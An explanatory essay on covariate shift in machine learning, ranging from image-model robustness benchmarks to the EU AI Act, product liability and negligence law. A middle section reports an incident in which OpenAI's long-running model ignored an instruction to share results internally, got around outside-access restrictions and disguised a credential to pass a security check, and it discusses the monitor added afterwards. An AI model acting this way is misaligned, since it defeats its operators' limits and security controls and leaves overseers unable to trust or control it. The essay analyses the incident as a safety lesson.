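where β is the line that ImageNet models follow. On the line calculated earlier for ObjectNet, a network with 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs should get about 36%. A network that got 50% would have an effective robustness of 14 points.

The researchers considered five explanations: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of phrases as labels, and the matching objective. To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these images with the text and another on the same images with category labels, and found that the text added no effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, which counts against size as the explanation.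 Only a more varied set of images produced large gains. Text helped indirectly by letting developers use varied web images without having people sort them into categories.

The result behind this explanation may not carry over to much more accurate models. In one comparison, the best network trained on the recovered text reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, less than half that of an ordinary ResNet-50. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

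If variety in the training data is the main cause, CLIP may do well on sketches largely because its training data, drawn from the web, includes many of them. Sketches would then hardly be a shift for CLIP. Broad training would reduce the number of conditions that are new to a model, but it would not make the model any better at handling those that remain.

### Darkness, fog and blur

Multimodal models take images and text and answer in words. In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) darkened pictures of rooms in five steps and asked such models multiple-choice questions about them. The darkest step reduces the exposure by nine stops, each of which halves the light, so 1/512 of the light remains and a white pixel falls from 255 to about 15. Every model lost accuracy as the light fell, and at the darkest step some did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the questions, without the pictures.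 One model answered "black" to 87.7% of the questions about colour, although black was correct for only 15.0%.

Darkening an image can reduce people's accuracy more than a model's. In a separate test with open-ended questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% to 66.8% when the researchers darkened the images by 7.5 stops, while the human score fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. A model receives the pixel values directly, so it may be able to use differences too small for a person to see on a screen.

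People also can't reliably judge by eye which images will be difficult for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested publicly downloadable models on 49 kinds of altered image. On a set of general questions about pictures, severe darkening lowered the nine main models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. Resizing and stretching caused the largest drops. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% with normal images and 40.0% with none, and its largest drop, 33.9 points, removed 70% of what it had gained from the images. Turning the pictures upside down also lowered scores substantially, but part of that drop may not be covariate shift, because the flip changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on top.

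Larger models have mixed results in real bad weather. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings from a car's camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. The models were asked whether a given sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Weather | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
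| Normal | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| Rain | 39.1% | 52.1% |
| Sleet | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| Snow | 48.2% | 55.0% |
| Fog | 37.8% | 57.4% |

Neither model is consistently worse in bad weather, but both are weak even in normal weather, since guessing among three levels would give about 33%. Gemini's figures may be too high because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the labels, although people checked the finished questions. When visibility was poor, both models nearly always chose a cautious action (92.2% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini), but a model that recommended caution every time would probably also do well on this task. Both were much worse at identifying where the risk was (53.3% and 68.3%).

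*NightIQA* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which scored 89.9% on questions about what night photographs showed and 73.3% on questions about their technical faults. A model may therefore describe a scene well but be mediocre at judging whether the image is good enough to rely on. A system like Tesla's degradation detector has to make that judgment.

High scores at night can be misleading too. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small models yes-or-no questions about driving. All six did better at night than on clear days, and the best scored 93.1% at night and 78.7% by day. Some answers, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, are easier to guess at night, so it is unlikely that the models saw better in the dark.

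*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could tell if a person was visible in computer-generated scenes. At 5.4 metres, gemma-3-4b-it was right 94.7% of the time, but its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" classes, was only 0.50. If 95% of the images showed a person, a model that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 95% and a macro-F1 of 0.49. Some other results do support the argument that general-purpose models are less exposed to covariate shift. At 23 metres, the best macro-F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.43 for YOLO11x, a conventional object detector.

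Neither Saxena and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues included glare as a separate condition, so their results help little in judging how such models would perform in low sun like that in the Tesla investigation.

### When the input is a prompt

When a language model works on a task, the input X is everything it has received so far: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, the output of tools such as a search engine, and the record of its own earlier steps. Under covariate shift, these inputs are more or less common in use than in training, but the right response to each stays the same. It is hard to check whether the right response has stayed the same because many requests have several good responses and no agreed label.

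In a long task, the model also helps to create its own inputs. Let x_t be the new material at step t, such as a web page or an error message, and let a_t be the model's action. The probability of a whole run is

Π P(x_t | earlier steps) · f(a_t | x_t, earlier steps),

where f(a_t | …) is the probability that the model takes that action. The distribution of inputs therefore depends on f. A new model that keeps trying where the old one gave up will reach pages and error messages that the old one never saw, even if users ask for exactly the same things.

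The number of steps in a task also matters. If each step has a 0.1% chance of leading to a situation that no test covered, the chance of meeting at least one such situation is about 1% after 10 steps and 63% after 1,000.

Outsiders can rarely measure this kind of shift. Importance weights and two-sample tests need at least a sample of the training inputs, and the companies behind the leading models mostly keep their training data private. Even a developer with full access has to decide which training data to compare with the deployment inputs, because models are trained in stages. Legal contracts, for instance, may be common in the text used in the first stage but rare among the examples used later to train the model to follow instructions.

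Comparing test prompts with real ones is more practical. Test prompts are often shorter, cleaner and less varied. The image tests above mostly used one scene, one question and a few possible answers. An office worker may instead upload forty scanned pages, some upside down, with an instruction that contradicts one of the pages.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company gave staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused that access after the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

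In one incident, the model was instructed to share its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the benchmark it was working on required a public submission. It followed the benchmark's rules and, after an hour, found a way around the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up. In another incident, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and, when a security check blocked it, disguised a credential to get through.

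OpenAI does not describe the earlier tests in detail or give a failure rate, so it is hard to tell exactly what they lacked. Its explanation is that tests intended for models that work for shorter periods can miss the effects of persistence, and that a series of steps can be unacceptable together even if each looks harmless. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. The public submission happened during an internal evaluation, so testing could expose the behaviour if a run lasted long enough, but a ten-minute test would have ended before the model found a way out.

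OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity, so it restored limited access. This replay test has the same weakness as Tesla's comparison of its update with known crashes, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to such incidents.

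### Was it covariate shift?

In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) match causes of distribution shift with safety problems. They call covariate shift "individual selection bias" and give it the strict definition. They pair it with data pruning, in which a developer tries to train a model on a small, selected part of a dataset so that it does about as well as one trained on everything. Both problems involve training on one distribution of inputs and performing well on another.

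Liu and colleagues place data pruning under the safety category "AI democracy", because cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced models. This has little to do with an agent that evades restrictions. Their other categories are security, fairness and trustworthiness, and they acknowledge that the four leave out many safety issues.

Their definition of covariate shift is more useful here than their categories. Let X be the record of a run and Y the permitted next step. If long runs were rarer in OpenAI's tests than in use, P(X) changed. P(Y|X) stayed the same, because an instruction to share results only internally means the same after an hour as after a minute. The difference between tests and use therefore fits the definition fairly well, and it helps to explain why the tests missed the behaviour.

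Covariate shift helps explain why a model follows an instruction on short runs but forgets it on long ones. The long runs are unfamiliar inputs, and OpenAI reports that training models to retain instructions over them helped. Covariate shift does not explain why the model disguised the credential. That model understood its situation, and it stated openly in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around the check. It handled a new obstacle competently but did something unwanted. Earlier models had generally stopped when they hit such restrictions, which suggests that the important change was in the model rather than in its inputs.

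Training might penalize a model only for failing to complete a task, while users also care whether it stays within its limits. The model could then complete tasks well on every input, familiar or new, and still break the limits whenever that helped. Importance weights would not correct this, because they leave the loss function unchanged. It is not known whether OpenAI's training had this flaw. One test would be to give the model tasks like those it was trained on, but with a restriction in the way. If it evades the restriction there too, new inputs are not the cause.

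### Assessing risk without a list of uses

Safety engineers often derive risks from a system's uses. For a car, they can consider what might go wrong in each condition in the operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no such list, and a log of past requests is only a partial substitute because many future requests may be of kinds it doesn't contain. If 3,000 of 10,000 logged requests are each the only one of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate gives a 30% chance that the next request will be of a new kind, compared with 0.5% in the earlier driving example.

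A developer can instead start from what the model can access. A model without internet access cannot publish anything online, whatever its task. This sensibly limits an open-ended list of uses, but OpenAI's model got around a restriction of this kind, so the assessment has to include the chance that the restriction fails.

Wide deployment produces evidence faster. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but a service handling a million tasks a day would produce about ten such failures on the first day, and one correction could then protect every user. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its own case, in which it limited access and watched for problems. But at a million tasks a day, the failure would affect the first users before anyone had corrected it. Some failures might also go unnoticed at any scale, such as a wrong figure that an agent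 puts into a report nobody checks.

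## What do laws and safety standards require developers to foresee?

Lawmakers and standards bodies mostly start from a product's intended use and require the maker to work out what could go wrong in that use. We can compare their rules using a hypothetical warehouse robot that carries goods and stops when its camera and neural network detect a person in the way. Its maker trained and tested the network under fluorescent tubes. Two years after the sale, a customer replaces the tubes with dimmable LED lamps, which dim by switching on and off several hundred times a second. People don't notice the flicker, but the camera's exposures are so short that dark bands cross its images.

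Anyone can still recognize a person in a banded image, so the correct label is unchanged and this is covariate shift. Suppose the robot missed 0.01% of people under the tubes and misses 2% under the new lamps.

### Risk management under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main safety duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include safety components of many regulated products, as well as systems for purposes such as hiring and policing. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to manage risks in four steps throughout a system's lifecycle.

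1. Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from monitoring after the sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified for intended use.

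Read literally, the duty to adopt measures does not cover risks from misuse or risks found through monitoring. This probably makes little difference for risks found through monitoring, because the process repeats. Once a customer reports that the robot nearly hit somebody under the new lamps, the risk is known, and the provider has to include it in the next round. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the expected measures to foreseeable misuse. Recitals are not strictly binding, but EU courts give them considerable weight.

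The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A full estimate for the robot would need to cover how often it meets people under flickering lamps, how often it misses them and how badly a collision would hurt them. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The lamp problem qualifies because a longer exposure would weaken the bands and a warning in the manual would at least alert the customer.

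The provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for those it cannot eliminate, and give customers the necessary information. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The robot's maker might choose a maximum miss rate of 0.1% and test with 3,000 people. If the robot misses none of them, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that the miss rate under the test conditions is no higher than 0.1%. Article 9 requires the thresholds to suit the intended purpose, but it does not specify which lamps to use in the test.

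### Is a change of lamps misuse?

Covariate shift can arise without misuse. The robot's customer still uses it to carry goods in a warehouse, as the maker intended. Whether the intended purpose covers the new lamps depends on what the maker wrote, because the Act's definition includes the "specific context and conditions of use" given in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the maker promises in a brochure that the robot works in any warehouse, its intended purpose includes working under LED lamps.

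If the manual instead restricts the robot to fluorescent lighting, a customer who runs it under other lighting is using it outside its intended purpose. But the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Building owners regularly replace lamps, often without checking the robot's manual. The maker would therefore have to consider a change in lighting whether or not the manual restricts it.

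Whether the change counts as intended use or foreseeable misuse still affects what the maker has to do about it. According to Recital 65, addressing foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the system specific additional training, which seems to mean retraining the model. This exemption does not cover intended use. A manual that defines intended use narrowly could therefore spare the maker from collecting images under LED lamps, but the maker would still need to take some other measure, such as adding a warning. Under the recital, the instructions should also include foreseeable circumstances that may create risks during intended use or misuse.

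### "Reasonably foreseeable" and "acceptable"

The Act defines neither "reasonably foreseeable risk" nor "acceptable" risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered all known and foreseeable risks, and lawmakers later added "reasonably" before "foreseeable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* compared that proposal with the Council's and the Parliament's amendments before the wording was final.

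One interpretation, borrowed from the economics of negligence law, is that the provider should keep looking for risks as long as the expected benefit of another test exceeds its cost. Suppose testing the robot under one more type of lamp costs €5,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause €1 million of harm. The expected benefit is €50,000, so the maker should run the test. If the only untested lights are a film crew's strobes, and the chance of finding such a fault is 0.01%, the expected benefit is €100 and the maker can skip the test. On this reading, what is "reasonably foreseeable" depends on the cost of testing as well as on what the maker already suspects.

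Several standards could define what counts as acceptable. Suppose a flicker sensor costs €300 per robot and would reduce the expected cost of injuries by €100 over the robot's life.

- Under a plain cost–benefit test, the maker can leave the sensor out, since it costs more than it saves.
- Safety engineers often require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The maker could then omit the sensor only if its cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If that meant more than ten times the benefit, the maker would have to fit it.
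- The original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which would require the sensor whatever it cost.

The final text supports no single standard. Lawmakers dropped "as far as possible", and the Act's aim of supporting innovation favours some attention to cost. But "technically feasible" does not refer to cost, and lawmakers rejected a proposal from the Parliament to add an explicit reasonableness test to the rule on acceptable risk. A plain cost–benefit test therefore seems the hardest standard to reconcile with the wording, and it is difficult to apply to harms such as discrimination, which have no obvious price. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the strictness of the controls to both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk. That would suit covariate shift, where the size of the model's error is often the most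 uncertain part of the risk.

### Data, robustness and monitoring

Article 10 addresses the cause of covariate shift more directly than the Act's other rules. Providers must use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data that reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system is meant to work. A maker that sells its robot for use in any warehouse would need images taken under the lamps common in warehouses, including dimmed LEDs. But the duty extends only as far as the intended purpose requires, so a system with a narrower purpose can use a narrower dataset.

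Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the Act's "robustness" with a machine learning model's ability to keep performing despite noise and distribution shift, such as the altered images from a new X-ray machine. Deliberate attacks fall under the Act's separate cybersecurity requirement.

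This reading seems right, although the wording fits covariate shift imperfectly. The new lamps are neither an error nor a fault, and hardly an inconsistency. The duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle fits better, and a recital on robustness mentions "unexpected situations". Article 15 is also not limited to foreseeable changes, so the robot's maker might have to build in some general resilience to conditions it never thought of. The Act mentions backup systems as one way to do this, and a laser scanner that detects obstacles under any lamps would be one.

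The Act is less clear about how robust a system must be. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its specific meaning for robustness. They add that the provider must still take account of the intended purpose, the state of the art and the residual risk that Article 9 allows. The Act doesn't define "consistent" performance either. One definition they discuss is low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy, but a robot that always failed to detect 2% of people would meet it.

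The choice of measure also affects which system counts as more robust. Researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls between ordinary and shifted data. The robot detects 99.99% of people under the old lamps and 98% under the new ones, a fall of 1.99 points. A rival that detects 95% and then 94% would count as more robust, even though it misses three times as many people under the new lamps. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to settle questions such as which measure to use. A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the Act.

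Article 72 requires the provider to systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs after the sale, throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check whether it still meets the requirements. The data may come from customers or other sources. A log of collisions would reveal the robot's problem only after it had hit somebody, so the maker could also record image statistics that would reveal the bands, or ask customers to report changes to the building.

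### Dates, and a gap for machinery

These duties are not yet in force for most purposes. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also dropped a planned mandatory template for monitoring plans in favour of guidance and a voluntary template, both due by 2 September 2027.

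The monitoring duty in Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, and the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so the duty probably binds no one before December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Covariate shift does not change a system's design, so a hiring system first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules however much its applicants changed. If the provider then redesigned the system to cope with the new applicants, it might have to comply in full, which gives providers a reason to avoid such redesigns. Providers of systems intended for public authorities,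 however, must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change the design.

The warehouse robot would normally count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved to a list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the change excludes the Act's technical obligations. The Commission must instead add requirements reflecting the Act's Articles 9, 10, 15 and 72, among others, to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the robot's maker must still assess risks in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse under existing machinery law.

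Developers can have to foresee how a system might fail to determine whether it is high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or is one whose failure or malfunction endangers them. The robot's person detector meets the first condition. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that software that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically qualify if its failure creates no such risk. A route planner meant to save time could still qualify if a bad route sent the robot through a crowded corridor. For this reason, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers to consider realistic failure modes as well as the stated purpose.

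### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of their reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale through products and services built on the model. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

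Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 contains no explicit robustness requirement.

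If the robot's maker had built its person detector on such a model, the model's provider would probably not have to foresee new lamps in one warehouse, because an injury there is not a systemic risk. The robot's maker would be responsible for that, as the provider of the finished system. A weakness shared by thousands of products might come closer to the definition of systemic risk, but the model provider's duty would still concern the large-scale effect rather than each change of lighting.

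### Product liability

The rules described so far cover what companies must do before anyone is hurt, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines when they must compensate people afterwards. Member states must apply it through national law to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

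A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use" and the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The robot's network is fixed, so learning is not relevant here, but a court would consider it if the network had adapted to the banded images and become worse at detecting people. If the robot injured a worker, the worker would have a good argument that carrying goods under LED lamps is foreseeable use and that people may expect the robot to stop for them there. The warehouse owner could not claim for broken shelves, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

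The maker might reply that the robot was safe when it left the factory and became defective only when the customer changed the lamps. The worker could answer that the network had the weakness from the start. The maker also loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a safety update, within its control.

Manufacturers also have a defence if they prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product came onto the market or while it remained under their control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew. Camera engineers have long known that pulsed LEDs can put bands across images, so the robot's maker would probably fail even if none of its staff had heard of the problem. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions.

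The directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Once the new AI requirements for machinery apply, evidence of unrepresentative training data could therefore help an injured worker prove a claim.

### Operational design domains

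Safety engineers try to make risks easier to foresee by limiting a system to its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it should work. For driving systems, the definition from SAE International, an engineering standards body, covers location, time of day, traffic, the road and the weather. A system that drives without constant human supervision must recognize when it is about to leave this domain and respond, for instance by asking a person to take over.

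The domain limits only the attributes that its developers think to include. Suppose the robot's domain specifies level floors and at least 300 lux of light. If the new lamps provide an average of 300 lux, the robot is still inside its domain, because the domain sets a limit on brightness but not on the flicker that causes the bands. The maker could add a limit on flicker, but only after recognizing that flicker matters.

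Gadd's *Handling change during operation*, guidance for autonomous vehicles published by the University of York, lists lighting among the main sources of change and calls change "predictable to an extent but often unpredictable". He recommends sensors that a given change doesn't affect, such as radar when the light varies, and datasets that include both typical and unusual changes. If a system can't cope with a change, he thinks it is still very useful for the system to detect the change and locate it in the image.

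### ISO 21448

Engineers traditionally looked for faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise without a fault, when the design is inadequate for the situation, as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse. A triggering condition is one that leads an inadequate design to behave dangerously, as flickering lamps would for the robot. The standard does not apply to warehouse robots, but its way of sorting scenarios is easy to apply to them.

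| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Dimmed LED lamps, after a test has shown that the robot misses people | Fluorescent tubes |
| Unknown | Dimmed LED lamps, before anyone has considered them | An unlisted type of lamp that the robot happens to handle well |

Developers should reduce both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, they can change the design or restrict its use, then test the result. To find unknown hazards, they search more widely, for example with long drives in varied conditions and simulations of unusual combinations. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known group. The standard requires developers to show good reason to consider the remaining risk low enough, but not to show that no unknown hazards remain. Under the standard, they should also keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road.

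As in the day and night example, new proportions of familiar conditions are enough to undermine this judgement. Suppose that the robot's maker tested dimmed LED lamps, found the 2% miss rate and expected only 0.1% of encounters with people to take place under such lamps. The overall miss rate would be

0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 2% ≈ 0.012%,

which the maker might accept. In the customer's refitted building, every encounter takes place under the new lamps and the miss rate is 2%, about 170 times as high. The maker had foreseen the hazard correctly and was wrong only about how common it would be.

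### Advance plans for changing medical devices

A manufacturer that discovers such a shift may want to retrain its model, but a significant change to a regulated product can require a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another application.

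Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan is voluntary, and the changes must generally keep the device within its intended use. For example, the maker of a system that reads scans could plan to extend it to additional scanners, and specify in advance how much data it will collect from each one and what accuracy the new version must reach. The manufacturer therefore has to foresee the kind of change it will need, but not which scanners hospitals will buy.

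For the robot, a similar plan might allow retraining for any new lighting, provided that the new version misses no more than 0.1% of people under both the old and the new lamps. The AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are sold. Before going on sale, a system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented in that initial assessment do not trigger a new one.

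## Are failures under covariate shift unforeseeable?

When a system fails in new conditions, its maker may argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The maker can state this defence more precisely in terms of covariate shift.

1. Duties to manage risk assume that developers can work out a system's risks from its foreseeable uses.
2. Ordinary use can bring inputs unlike the training data.
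3. Test results do not settle how the model will behave on those inputs.
4. A list of foreseeable uses therefore does not yield a list of risks.

All this makes the failures unforeseeable only if the developer also had no reasonable way to get the missing information. That is doubtful for most of the failures described so far.

### How well each step holds up

Step 1 overstates the assumption the rules are based on. Risk assessment under the EU AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but providers must also test the system and monitor it after sale. Under ISO 21448, carmakers search for hazards nobody has identified yet. These requirements would not make much sense if a list of uses were enough to identify a system's risks.

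Step 2 is well supported. In the previous section's example, the robot began to miss far more people after a routine change of the warehouse's lamps. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) also attributes the foreseeability problem mainly to the unpredictability of AI systems rather than to learning after the sale. It expects safety rules to forbid such learning where it could change a certified system's behaviour.

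Step 3 is true of the tests a developer has already run. In worlds A and B, the same labelled day images and unlabelled night images were compatible with both a perfect detector and a useless one. But a developer can run more tests, and testing on as few as 50 labelled pedestrians can reveal a high miss rate. Even a test on a different copy of a network can help, since all 50 copies of ResNet-50 did far worse on pixelated images.

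Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, but it concerns only what a developer can learn from a list of uses. If the list includes driving into the sunset, somebody still has to measure the miss rate at sunset, just as somebody has to measure the strength of a bridge's steel even when the bridge's uses are known.

### Glare and an unlisted jacket

A company that sells cars with cameras can foresee changes in light, since the sun is low twice a day. But it can foresee this change in the inputs without knowing how the model will respond.

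Suppose instead the warehouse's staff get new winter jackets with a pattern that the robot's network mistakes for stacked boxes. The correct label for someone wearing the jacket is still "person", so this is also covariate shift, but nobody had listed the pattern as a hazard.

| What a developer might foresee | Low sun | The patterned jacket |
|---|---|---|
| That inputs will change | Yes | Yes, since people's clothes change |
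| Which change will come | Yes | No |
| How the model will respond | Not without data, but a test can measure it | No |
| What harm may follow | A collision, though not how often or how severe | A collision, though not how often or how severe |

For glare, the remaining uncertainty is mostly quantitative, and the developer can reduce it by collecting labelled images in low sun. Uncertainty about combinations of conditions is harder to reduce. Twenty listed conditions make 190 pairs, and testing each pair on 50 labelled pedestrians would require 9,500 in total, which is expensive but which a large carmaker could afford. Testing combinations of three or four conditions soon becomes impractical, so a developer who has tested both glare and reflective clothing may still misjudge how the system will respond to a cyclist in reflective clothing on a wet road at sunset.

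The developer cannot test specifically for the jacket's pattern. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that examples of unforeseeable risks are awkward to give, because naming a risk in advance means foreseeing it. But the developer can still foresee the harm, because what happens when the robot fails to detect a person depends on the robot's weight, its speed and how close people walk to it, regardless of what confused the network. A bumper that stops the robot on contact, or a lower speed near people, would reduce the harm from the jacket, the lamps and causes that nobody has thought of. A developer can therefore have good reason to take a precaution without knowing which change of inputs will make it necessary.

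### The level of description

How foreseeable a failure seems also depends on how one describes it. Each of the following could describe the same crash.

- A car crashes in poor visibility.
- Its driving software fails to detect a stationary lorry in low sun.
- Sunlight reflected from the wet side of a white lorry makes the software classify the lorry as sky.

If every event that fits description A also fits description B, then

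P(A) ≤ P(B).

Adding detail to the description of a failure can never make the failure described more probable. After an accident, the injured person's lawyer will tend to describe the failure broadly and the developer's lawyer will tend to describe it narrowly, and both descriptions may be true.

A narrow description can also mislead a developer before the accident. Suppose low sun can cause a dangerous misreading in 1,000 ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on a given drive into the sun. A developer who considers them one at a time could dismiss every one, but the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 1,000.

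It seems best to choose the level of description according to what precaution was available. If the car could have slowed down whenever the sun saturated its cameras, the relevant description is "a crash in low sun", because slowing down would have worked against all 1,000 misreadings. If the only possible precaution was to train the network on wet white lorries, the narrower description is fairer to the developer. "The software may make mistakes" is too broad to be useful, since it is true of every such product and the only precaution it suggests is not selling it.

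### What negligence law requires

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a sufficiently foreseeable kind. Courts do not usually require the exact course of events to have been foreseeable.

The standard British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps and explored the hole. After they climbed out, the lamp fell in, and its paraffin vaporized and exploded. The younger boy fell into the hole and suffered severe burns. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion. In 1963 the House of Lords, then the highest court for such appeals, allowed his appeal because it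 was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might be burned.

American courts have reached similar results. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts *United Novelty v Daniels*, a 1949 case in which a worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, causing the machine to explode. The court imposed liability because it was foreseeable that gasoline near a flame would explode, even if the rat's role was not foreseeable.

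Under this approach, the robot's maker could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody expected a network to mistake a jacket for boxes, because hitting a person is the obvious danger of a heavy machine that moves among people.

But courts do not always describe the kind of harm so broadly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, which the English Court of Appeal decided soon after *Hughes*, a cover slipped into a bath of molten chemicals, and shortly afterwards a chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. A splash from the falling cover would have been foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim. If the court had described the danger as burns from hot liquid, the worker would have had a much better case.

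Sometimes the kind of harm is new. Selbst discusses law professor Ryan Calo's hypothetical about a hybrid car that learns it uses less fuel if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage and the fumes kill the household. The designers expected crashes and empty tanks, but not carbon monoxide poisoning. Selbst considers this unrealistic for a tool with a single purpose, and he seems right about a pedestrian detector. His argument is less reassuring for recent general-purpose agents, such as the OpenAI model that disguised a credential to get past a security check. However, he suggests that courts may regard a wider range of harms as foreseeable if people know a system could do almost anything.

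Foreseeability also matters when a court decides whether the defendant was careless. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that American juries consider how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions were available. They judge the risk the defendant created rather than the injury that happened. If two makers skip the same lamp test, and one maker's robot hits a box while the other's hits a worker, the makers are equally careless, though only the second has to compensate an injured person.

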